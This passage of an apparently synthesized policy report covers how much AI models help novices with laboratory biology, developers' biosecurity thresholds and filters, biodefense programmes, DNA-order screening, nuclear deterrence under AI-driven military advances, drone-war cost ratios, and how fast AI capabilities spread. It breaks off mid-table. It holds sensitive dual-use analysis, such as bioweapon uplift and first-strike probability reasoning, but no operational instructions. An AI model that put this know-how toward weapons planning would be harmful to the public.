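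AI may also be able to teach some of the missing skill. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Researchers then tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner in the lab.

### What 153 novices did with AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of LLM assistance for novices in laboratory biology. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. Three of the five formed the core sequence.

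Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
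| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI did not help people finish the core sequence, but it did seem to help them grow cells. The group with AI succeeded at this about six days sooner, although the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the work, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

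The main result rests on the nine people who finished, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It therefore rules out a very large benefit from the AI of mid-2025 but not a moderate one.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, they estimated a gain of only 1.32 times. Small gains could add up to more than that for an attacker who has to complete several steps. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. The estimate for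 the core sequence may be lower because the most capable people succeeded at every task with or without AI.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12 percent of beginners to finish the core sequence without AI and 27 percent to finish with it. They overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help.

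AI helps beginners much more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, with an accuracy of over 17 percent compared with about 5 percent for novices without it. Those with AI often came close to human experts or beat them. But novices with and without AI did about equally well on a test of long written answers about virology.

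### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial's relevance to newer AI depends on why so few people finished. If the others lacked practical skill, a better chatbot may not help much, but if the chatbots gave them bad advice, newer models could help a lot.

There is evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see the work done. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But in one task that required choosing materials, the models often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the other group but did not order the correct ones more often.

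*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, including where the older ones recommended the wrong materials. Lack of skill was therefore not the only reason participants failed, and the trial probably understates how much current models could help a beginner. The size of the difference is still unclear because no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public.

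The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack would be. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. An attacker would have to arrange everything without attracting attention, and commercial models have safety filters. However, an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might already have some training.

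Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI mainly helps beginners or people with training. Trained people can recognize a wrong answer and ask better questions, so they may gain more from the same model. There are far fewer trained people than beginners, but each would have less left to learn.

### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have been more worried than the trial alone would justify. Several have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm." OpenAI first applied this level to biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in the same year, and Google DeepMind added safeguards to a Gemini model after an early-warning alert. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had no definitive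 evidence that their models had crossed the thresholds, but they acted because they couldn't rule it out.

By 2026 Anthropic's assessment had become more worrying. Amodei wrote that measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought newer models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process. Anthropic kept the stricter protections on its later models, including a filter that blocks dangerous answers and makes up nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some of them.

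Later in 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates. In a hypothetical planning scenario, those who used the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, which it makes available to biodefense teams through a program for vetted organizations.

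These decisions are consistent with the trial. A doubling is well inside the range Hong and colleagues consider plausible, although a tripling is not. A company deciding on safeguards also considers whether its model might seriously help the most capable misuser, while the trial measured how much AI helped beginners on average. Safeguards are justified even at a fairly low probability of serious help, because a missed danger could be much worse than an unnecessary filter.

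In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. All the users were researchers outside the United States, Zaobao reports, and Anthropic banned their accounts. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr. Intent is hard to establish. David Kainer, a computational biologist quoted by Zaobao, points out that malicious and ordinary research often use very similar methods of analysis. Anthropic can monitor only its own customers, and nobody monitors models that people run on their own computers.

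### Rosalind Biodefense

Several programs aim to give defenders the benefit of the same models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes one that the company launched in May 2026, which lets approved developers of defensive tools use GPT-Rosalind for free. Eligible projects include disease modeling, outbreak surveillance, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. OpenAI also offers the model to selected agencies of the US government and its allies.

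Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab aims to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

OpenAI's action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), acknowledges that faster research is only part of the task. It states that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinical systems and public trust. The plan proposes to judge AI tools by whether they improve readiness in exercises and real use. Neither the plan nor the launch announcement includes a measured improvement, so for now the program is evidence only of what defenders intend to do. How much it could achieve depends on the kind of protection.

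### Vaccines and drugs

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international group that funds vaccine development, is among the organizations with access to GPT-Rosalind. Its 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorized about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, so meeting the goal would cut that time by more than two thirds.

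A hundred days is still long compared with how fast a disease can spread. The table shows how many infections a single case would lead to if nothing slowed the outbreak.

| Time until protection begins | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 10 days | Doubling every 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 64 | 8 | 3 |
| 60 days | 4,096 | 64 | 8 |
| 100 days | About 1 million | 1,024 | 32 |

Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, so the largest numbers are too high. They still show why a vaccine that arrives on schedule could come too late.

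AI can do little to shorten most of the 100 days. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days, so even an instant design would have saved very little time. The rest of the time went into trials, approval and production, which faster research doesn't shorten in the delay model. If a vaccine needs two doses three weeks apart and immunity takes another two weeks to develop, a trial needs five weeks before it can begin to show whether fully vaccinated people are protected. Vaccination would only begin on day 100, and most of the world would still be waiting for doses.

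Defenders can save more time by finishing some of the work before they know what the threat is. They can test a general vaccine technology in advance, so that regulators already understand its risks, and pay for factories that can switch to a new product. Amodei cites messenger-RNA vaccines, which developers can redesign for a particular virus or variant, as an early example. AI could help scientists prepare and test candidate vaccines against whole families of viruses, leaving less to do when a related virus appears.

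So far, the clearest results are in protein design. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes AI-designed proteins that attach to their targets about as strongly as antibodies already used as medicines. However, a drug needs more than strong attachment, and the review's experts saw continued refinement rather than a fundamental shift. AI designs also often fail to work as intended, according to Bengio and colleagues, so laboratories still have to test them. Even so, testing a batch of AI designs is much faster than devising each one by hand.

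Two American laboratories are trying to connect design and testing more closely. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI, simulation and experiments to find better candidates for countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to add GPT-Rosalind to a system that screens modified enzymes for use in treatments. These efforts could shorten the search for a drug but would not shorten human trials.

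AI is weaker at predicting how a virus will change. NTI reports that biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations and do badly on cases that differ greatly from their training data. This limits both defenders who want to prepare a vaccine for next year's variant and attackers who want to design their own, so better prediction would help both.

Broad-spectrum antivirals, which work against many viruses, would avoid some of the problem because companies could test them on existing diseases and governments could store them before an attack. They might still fail against a new virus, and patients would have to get them in time.

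### Detecting an outbreak early

Ordinary diagnostic tests are designed to detect a particular pathogen, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material in a sample, from a patient or wastewater, for example, and compares it with known sequences. It can reveal an unexpected pathogen before doctors notice an unusual number of patients.

Earlier warning would let defenders start responding while there were fewer cases, even if a vaccine still took 100 days.

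AI could help people interpret the data. OpenAI lists possible uses such as spotting anomalies, sorting suspicious sequences by urgency, and combining medical, genetic and agricultural reports. Radical Numerics, a startup, says it has built a model that can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If the model works as claimed, small clinics and remote laboratories could use it.

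Current models are also least reliable at interpreting new sequences, because an engineered pathogen might not resemble anything in their training data. A system that misses such a pathogen gives false reassurance, while too many false alarms use up the staff's attention and make it harder for them to take a real one seriously. If a network examined 10,000 samples a day and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, its staff would have to investigate ten false alarms every day, perhaps for years before a real one.

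Better analysis can't replace missing samples. Governments have to pay for collection sites, sequencing machines and staff, even when there is no outbreak. They also have to decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm, because a warning loses most of its value if officials spend weeks arguing about what to do.

### Screening orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders could prevent some attacks. Companies that make DNA for research laboratories can check their orders and refuse those that might help someone make a pathogen. RAND recommends combining this kind of control with restricted access, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response, because it thinks no single safeguard can be enough.

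For a long time, screening of synthetic DNA orders had large gaps. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that included a sequence from a dangerous virus. When he wrote, no US federal rule required suppliers to screen orders. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives called for stricter controls in an open letter, and by November the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise," according to a report in *Science* cited by Homeland Security Newswire.

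Coverage matters more than the quality of the average check. Suppose all 38 suppliers screened their orders, and each independently caught a dangerous one 95 percent of the time. A customer who could try every supplier would still have about an 86 percent chance (1 − 0.95^38) of getting the order filled. If suppliers shared warnings, the first refusal could alert all the others. Rules that apply in one country leave a similar gap unless other countries adopt them.

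AI-accelerated research could help people evade screening, but it could also improve screening. The simplest systems compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and AI can produce designs that resemble nothing on the list. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first companies in OpenAI's program, is developing software that screens sequences by function rather than by similarity to known threats. Its co-founder said the company was excited to test GPT-Rosalind for this work, so results are still to come. The software would need regular updates as design tools improve.

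Screening orders has an important advantage over screening for software flaws because a legitimate customer loses little by waiting a day for a check. Suppliers can therefore be slower and more suspicious than a program that has to stop an attack in progress.

### Masks, filters and germicidal light

Air filters, masks and germicidal ultraviolet light work against new airborne diseases as well as old ones. A government can use them without first running a trial on the new pathogen, and it can store masks for years.

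How much filters and lights help depends mainly on how many buildings have them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect R others. If a share s of infections happens in public buildings, a share c of those buildings has equipment, and the equipment prevents a share e of the infections there, then the new number is

R′ = R · (1 − s · c · e)

For example, suppose 60 percent of infections happen in public buildings and the equipment prevents 80 percent of those. A disease with R = 1.5 would stop growing once about 70 percent of the buildings had the equipment. With only half of them equipped, R′ would be 1.14, so the outbreak would continue, though much more slowly. A disease with R = 3 would keep spreading even if every public building had the equipment, because people would still infect each other at home and R′ would fall only to 1.56.

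The numbers are invented, but the formula shows that research can raise e by improving equipment, while c rises only when people buy and install it. AI might help engineers design cheaper lamps or more comfortable masks. OpenAI's action plan lists respiratory protection and clean-air technology among the things AI "may" speed up, but gives no example of this happening yet. Amodei also wants more research on air purification. If the main obstacle is that building owners don't want to pay for protection against something that may never happen, better designs will remove only part of it.

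### What could be ready before an attack

Physical protection is the closest to being ready in advance, because defenders know how to make it and it doesn't depend on identifying the pathogen. Screening and detection can also be in place beforehand, though both have to work against designs nobody has seen. Defenders can develop a vaccine for a particular new disease only after the disease appears.

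| Protection | What defenders can finish in advance | What has to wait for the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, filters and ultraviolet light | Purchase, storage and installation | Getting people to wear the masks |
| Screening of DNA orders | Legal rules, software and shared warnings | Recognizing an unfamiliar design |
| Detection by sequencing | Collection sites, laboratories and response plans | Identifying the pathogen and deciding to act |
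| Broad-spectrum antivirals | Trials against known diseases, and stockpiles | Checking that they work, and delivery to patients |
| Vaccines for a new disease | Vaccine technology, factories and trial plans | Final design, trials, approval, production and vaccination |

The protections in the table also make each other more effective. If filters and masks slowed an outbreak so that it doubled every ten days instead of every five, a single case would lead to about a thousand infections after 100 days instead of about a million. A vaccine that took 100 days would then arrive while the outbreak was still small. Without filters and masks, it might arrive after most of the damage was done.

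AI-accelerated research has so far contributed most to design, which is a small part of the work in the right-hand column and an even smaller part in the middle column. It could narrow the gap between an attack and a vaccine, but the protections that could close that gap entirely depend more on budgets and construction. Governments could start on these protections now with existing technology.

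## Weapons and defenses between states

Between states, offensive weapons can serve defensive purposes, and vice versa. A nuclear missile is an offensive weapon, but on a submarine that no enemy can find, its main effect is to discourage attack. Missile defenses can make it less risky for their owner to attack. Faster progress in defense may therefore leave both sides less secure.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. When two rivals both have this capability, neither could strike first without suffering such damage. The main question is whether AI-accelerated research could take this capability away from one of them.

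### How a shield can make an attack safer

Suppose state B has 500 warheads and state A has a shield that can stop 50. If B launched everything, 450 warheads would get through, so the shield would hardly help. But if A struck first and destroyed 90 percent of B's warheads, the shield could stop the remaining 50, so it would save A's cities only if A attacked first.

B can make the same calculation and might build another 500 warheads, so that 100 would survive the attack and 50 would get through. It might also plan to launch as soon as its radars detect incoming missiles, which leaves little time to recognize a false alarm. A would then have paid for missile defenses only to face twice as many warheads, and both states would run a higher risk of accidental war.

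A Chinese government white paper, described in Arms Control Today, accuses the United States of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense on purpose." It says China is responding by making its missiles better able to get past defenses and its nuclear forces better able to survive an attack.

Other defenses, such as quieter submarines and better-hidden launchers, protect the weapons a state would use to retaliate rather than its cities. They make an enemy's first strike less attractive without making it safer for their owner to strike first.

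### Whether AI could make a first strike possible

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming first strike has been infeasible because of cost, not physics. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. A state with a large AI lead could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes and locate mobile launchers, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken leaders' moral reluctance to order one.

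Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that seawater blocks most radar, that only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and that modern submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide. They said AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

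Specialists mostly agree that submarines will stay hidden for now. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offers a real but incremental improvement in detection. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that new undersea technologies can protect submarines as well as threaten them.

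AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can study, and AI is good at recognizing a known vehicle in a huge set of images. But the country that owns the launchers can cover roads with netting, build decoys or move the trucks when it is cloudy. These countermeasures are cheap and don't require equally good AI, which weakens an argument based on cost.

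An attacker also has to find nearly everything at once. Suppose B has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and A has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, A destroys all 110 only 33 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent each, A still fails about one time in ten. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. In reality the chances would be linked, since a flaw in A's sensors could save many of B's weapons and a breakthrough could expose them all.

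*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk. If the strike succeeds with probability π and failure brings damage D, then, leaving out the cost of the strike itself, success has to be worth at least

V = D · (1 − π)/π

Raising π from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the threshold from a ninth of D to a ninety-ninth. But if D is 20 million deaths, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of success would still lose an average of 200,000 of its own citizens.

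The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any leader could know π. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and no state could rehearse it against real submarines and command networks. AI could produce better simulations, but nobody could check them against a real case. Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and Fearon also includes more capable systems.

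Fearon also argues that no AI can break the laws of physics or predict which route a general will take if the general chooses it by flipping a coin in private. Deterrence could fail if AI could do anything imaginable, including control enemy leaders' minds, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

Cyberattack is the most uncertain route. Lawfare notes that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though AI might help attackers reach the systems that transmit launch orders. The American systems have more than 150 parts, with a lot of duplication. Winter-Levy thinks an attack might delay retaliation long enough to help a physical strike. But testing the attack on the real network could reveal it, and some forces can retaliate after losing contact with their government. British submarines carry a letter from the prime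 minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate.

An attacker could still make smaller gains. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against today's forces, but he expects the other side to respond with more weapons and new ways to hide them. He considers a planned attack unlikely and sees greater danger in a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

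### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed "Star Wars," a research program to develop a system that would protect the United States from Soviet missiles. The program spent about $30 billion and ended in 1993 without deploying such a system. Its best-known later proposal, Brilliant Pebbles, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, but the government abandoned it because of its cost.

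In 1985, Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze said that a missile defense must be cheaper to expand than the force it is meant to stop, because otherwise the enemy can defeat it by building more missiles. This requirement explains much of the difficulty of building a shield. Research could improve the lasers, sensors and interceptors, and the defense could still fail to meet it. But the Soviet Union's collapse also removed the main reason to build a shield, so the history doesn't prove that one was impossible.

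Pimpale thinks AI could help a leading state pass the test. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. AI then cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, and defense becomes the better investment. However, he forecasts only a tenfold cut, which would make the two prices equal.

Pimpale's cost data don't support even a tenfold cut. At two rocket companies he examined, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and building and launching the rockets 31 to 51 percent. If AI eliminated the first two entirely, total costs would fall by between half and two thirds. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from production, which includes materials and welding as well as office work. Pimpale expects savings there too. For example, a device that satellites use to measure their orientation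 can cost over $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

Decoys raise the cost of missile defense. If each missile released nine decoys that the defender couldn't distinguish from the warhead, the defender would need ten interceptors per missile. At $100,000 each, the interceptors would cost $1 million, as much as the missile. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

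An enemy can also bypass a shield. According to Fearon, Russian worries about American missile defense appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile interceptors can't stop. He adds that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country. AI would have to block all these routes too to make a shield dependable.

### Drones over Ukraine

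Drone warfare is a more recent test, and it has changed much faster. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design that cost as little as $35,000 each. In 2022 Ukraine relied heavily on expensive missiles to stop them. By 2025 it was mass-producing small interceptor drones that crash into their targets. The interceptors went from prototype to mass production in a few months, according to The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful – and cheap – new drone killers*.

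The table compares the prices of individual weapons. Most of the prices come from Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). The price of the Molniya, a simple front-line attack drone, comes from Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026).

| Attacker's weapon | Defender's weapon | Attacker's price divided by defender's |
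|---|---|---|
| Shahed, $35,000 | Patriot missile, over $3 million | About 0.01 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | NASAMS missile, about $1 million | About 0.03 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Interceptor drone, $3,000 to $5,000 | 7 to 12 |
| Molniya, $1,500 | Interceptor drone, $3,000 to $5,000 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The new interceptors changed the cost ratio against Shahed drones from very bad for the defender to good. But the same interceptor costs more than a Molniya drone, so even within one war, which side has the cost advantage depends on the drone used in the attack.

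The price of a single weapon also leaves out misses and equipment. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said interceptors made about 6,300 flights in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or about one for every four flights. If every flight used up an interceptor, each drone destroyed would have cost roughly $12,600 to $21,000 in interceptors, still less than the price of a Shahed. Some interceptors probably came back unused, since President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put their success rate above 60 percent.

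Radars, vehicles and training add to the cost of shooting down a drone. A Ukrainian charity that supplies teams that shoot down reconnaissance drones divided the cost of all its equipment by the number of drones they had downed. The result was about $5,870 per drone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A new recipe against Russian Shahed drones* (2025), although people often describe the exchange as a $500 drone destroying a $50,000 one. The cost per downed drone falls as teams reuse their equipment.

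Russia adapted too, fitting drones with infrared lights to blind the interceptors' pilots, arming some with air-to-air missiles, and sending cheap decoys that made up about a third of its mass attacks. It then turned to jet-powered Shaheds, which give defenders less time to react. In October 2026 Ukraine stopped 89 percent of conventional Shaheds but only 66 percent of jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), so the jet-powered ones were about three times as likely to get through.

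Ukraine's results against the jets soon improved. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reported that Ukraine stopped 77 percent of them in the week of November 22 to 28. Russia launched 1,126 jets that week, a pace of about 4,800 a month. An expert quoted earlier in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) had said Russia planned to produce at least 3,000 a month by the end of the year and questioned whether its industry could do so.

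Defending against the jet-powered Shaheds costs more. Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026) prices one of the 2025 interceptors at about $2,500 and a new jet-powered interceptor at just under $10,000. Ukraine has capped the price of two small anti-aircraft missiles now in development at $20,000 each. Against ballistic missiles, Ukraine still depends on Patriots and doesn't have enough of them.

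These figures come mostly from Ukraine's armed forces, which have reasons to report success, and outsiders can't fully check them. Even a high interception rate can allow a lot of damage. In one autumn week, Ukraine reported stopping 91 percent of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones at the front, but about 100 a day still got through.

The drone war in Ukraine is better evidence about fast adaptation than about AI-accelerated research. Ukraine's success has depended on mass production, sensors and skilled pilots as well as new designs. Each side has been able to counter the other within months because drones are cheap and quick to build. If AI shortened the design work further, the advantage might change hands more often, with neither side keeping it.

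Drones can help invaders as well as defenders. Fearon notes that they helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russia. He guesses that AI would favor defenders in land wars, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them.

### A sudden lead by one state

If rival states advance at the same pace, each can answer the other's new sensors with new ways to hide. Some writers therefore worry less about attackers in general than about one state getting far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that such a lead could give a state a "strategic monopoly" on power. Pimpale's argument also depends on a gap between states, because costs have to fall for only one side.

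In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson compares America's AI lead over China with its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. He thinks China may be tempted to act before the lead becomes decisive, perhaps by asserting control over Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because the United States did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

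*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state to reach AGI will dominate its rival so completely that no second strike is possible. Fearon rejects that assumption. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A state with AGI might become much richer and have far better drones, but it would still have to fear retaliation.

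The other reply is that a state with a lead in AI doesn't gain a lead in weapons until it builds them. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. Fearon adds that armed forces then have to learn to use what the factories produce. Ferguson's own account of the 2026 war with Iran supports the argument about production. AI helped American forces find targets quickly, but they also used up munitions that will take many months to replace.

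Anthropic estimated that rivals would match its Mythos model within 6 to 18 months. If the lead stayed that short, the lagging state would have comparable AI long before the leader could finish a network of satellites and interceptors. This argument is weaker if the lead keeps growing or if AI also speeds up construction.

Slow construction can also hurt the state that is behind. Generous and colleagues, two of whom work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, write that defense planning has relied on weapons programs and science advancing at compatible speeds. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, while AI can produce discoveries much sooner than planners expect. They calculate that at the rate of progress before 2016, protein structure predictions would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s.

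As another invented example, suppose the leading state takes six years to build what it needs for a first strike. Its rival notices after two years and needs three more to add launchers and decoys, so it is ready a year early. If AI cut the leader's construction time to two years, and the rival noticed after one but still needed three more, the rival would be ready two years late.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. But a temporary lead does not always make a disarming strike possible. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits, but it was never good enough for such a strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not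 certain enough to justify the risk.

The argument about slow hardware doesn't apply to software, because a state could use a new cyber capability almost at once. Fearon thinks an AI that disabled an enemy's military networks while protecting its owner's could greatly help conventional forces, at least briefly. The effect on nuclear forces would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need physical weapons to destroy them.

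Fearon expects AI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups with access to weapons of mass destruction, not from a state with a sudden lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that relying on AI for military decisions could make a major war more likely, whether or not anyone is ahead.

A lead could also cause a war without being decisive. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack its rival's data centers first. Pimpale thinks such fears could lead states to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning, years before anyone had built the systems they feared. Mueller also sees a less dangerous possibility, in which China is content to let the United States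 reach AGI first, then copies the technology and tries to put it to better use.

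## Who gets new capabilities first, and whether protection can be put ahead

Defenders with a head start can repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. The companies that spend the most on training AI models usually reach new capabilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that these companies may be able to use their lead to protect others. Governments and funders can also try to give defenders a lead by paying for protective technology sooner or by slowing the most dangerous research.

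### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Pilz and colleagues start from the cost of training a model. If a developer spends i dollars on computing power, the model's performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h is the amount of computation the money buys and f_a is the performance the developer gets from that computation. Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a.

As hardware and algorithms improve, a fixed budget buys a better model each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper, so more people can do it, which they call the access effect. Small developers therefore gain abilities that only the leaders used to have, while the leaders move on to new ones.

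Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing power, and two years later another company claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a developer whose budget was r times smaller than the leader's would be about

L = 2 · log₁₀(r)

years behind. A tenth of the budget would mean a lag of two years, and a hundredth would mean four. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that both developers have equally good staff and methods and that neither copies the other.

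AI-accelerated research could shorten or lengthen the lags. If it doubled the rate at which training costs fall for everyone, both lags would halve, but defenders would still need as long as before to install their protections. The lags could instead grow, because leading developers now keep most of their new methods secret and could use their own models to discover more. They have also increased their spending much faster than others. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3.

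### Where a lead does not help

A lead in AI matters less on tasks where better models stop being more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader can hardly improve on them and everyone else can catch up. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, attackers only need a model good enough to reach it. The leader can still run more copies of its model than attackers can, which helps with searching millions of lines of code but helps less with a problem that has no known solution.

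Some fields may favor the attacker so strongly that a better model is not enough for the defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

Some dangerous capabilities may also appear outside the leading companies. Training an early version of AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, so a small group could afford to train a specialized biological model of that size. Most of the high-risk biological tools that Bengio and colleagues describe are already open source, so defenders have no head start with them.

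A developer also has to notice a capability before it can help others prepare. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after release, when attackers can discover them too. A developer also can't safely put its most advanced model in charge of defending a power grid if it can't reliably control that model.

Even a reliable model may not be allowed to do defensive work. Automated cyber defenses may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, and AI that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. Pilz and colleagues add that companies may not build defensive tools unless governments pay them to.

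### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models largely determine how long a head start lasts, because their developers can't withdraw them or control who uses them. Brockman and Saxe estimate the lag at a few months, and Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. The December 2026 forecast by Haigh, of Britain's NCSC, implies about a year at most.

These estimates are informed judgments rather than measurements, but in all of them the lead is closer to months than to many years. The table compares both ends of Anthropic's range with the time some protections take, using figures from earlier sections.

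| Protection | Time needed | Ready within 6 months? | Ready within 18 months? |
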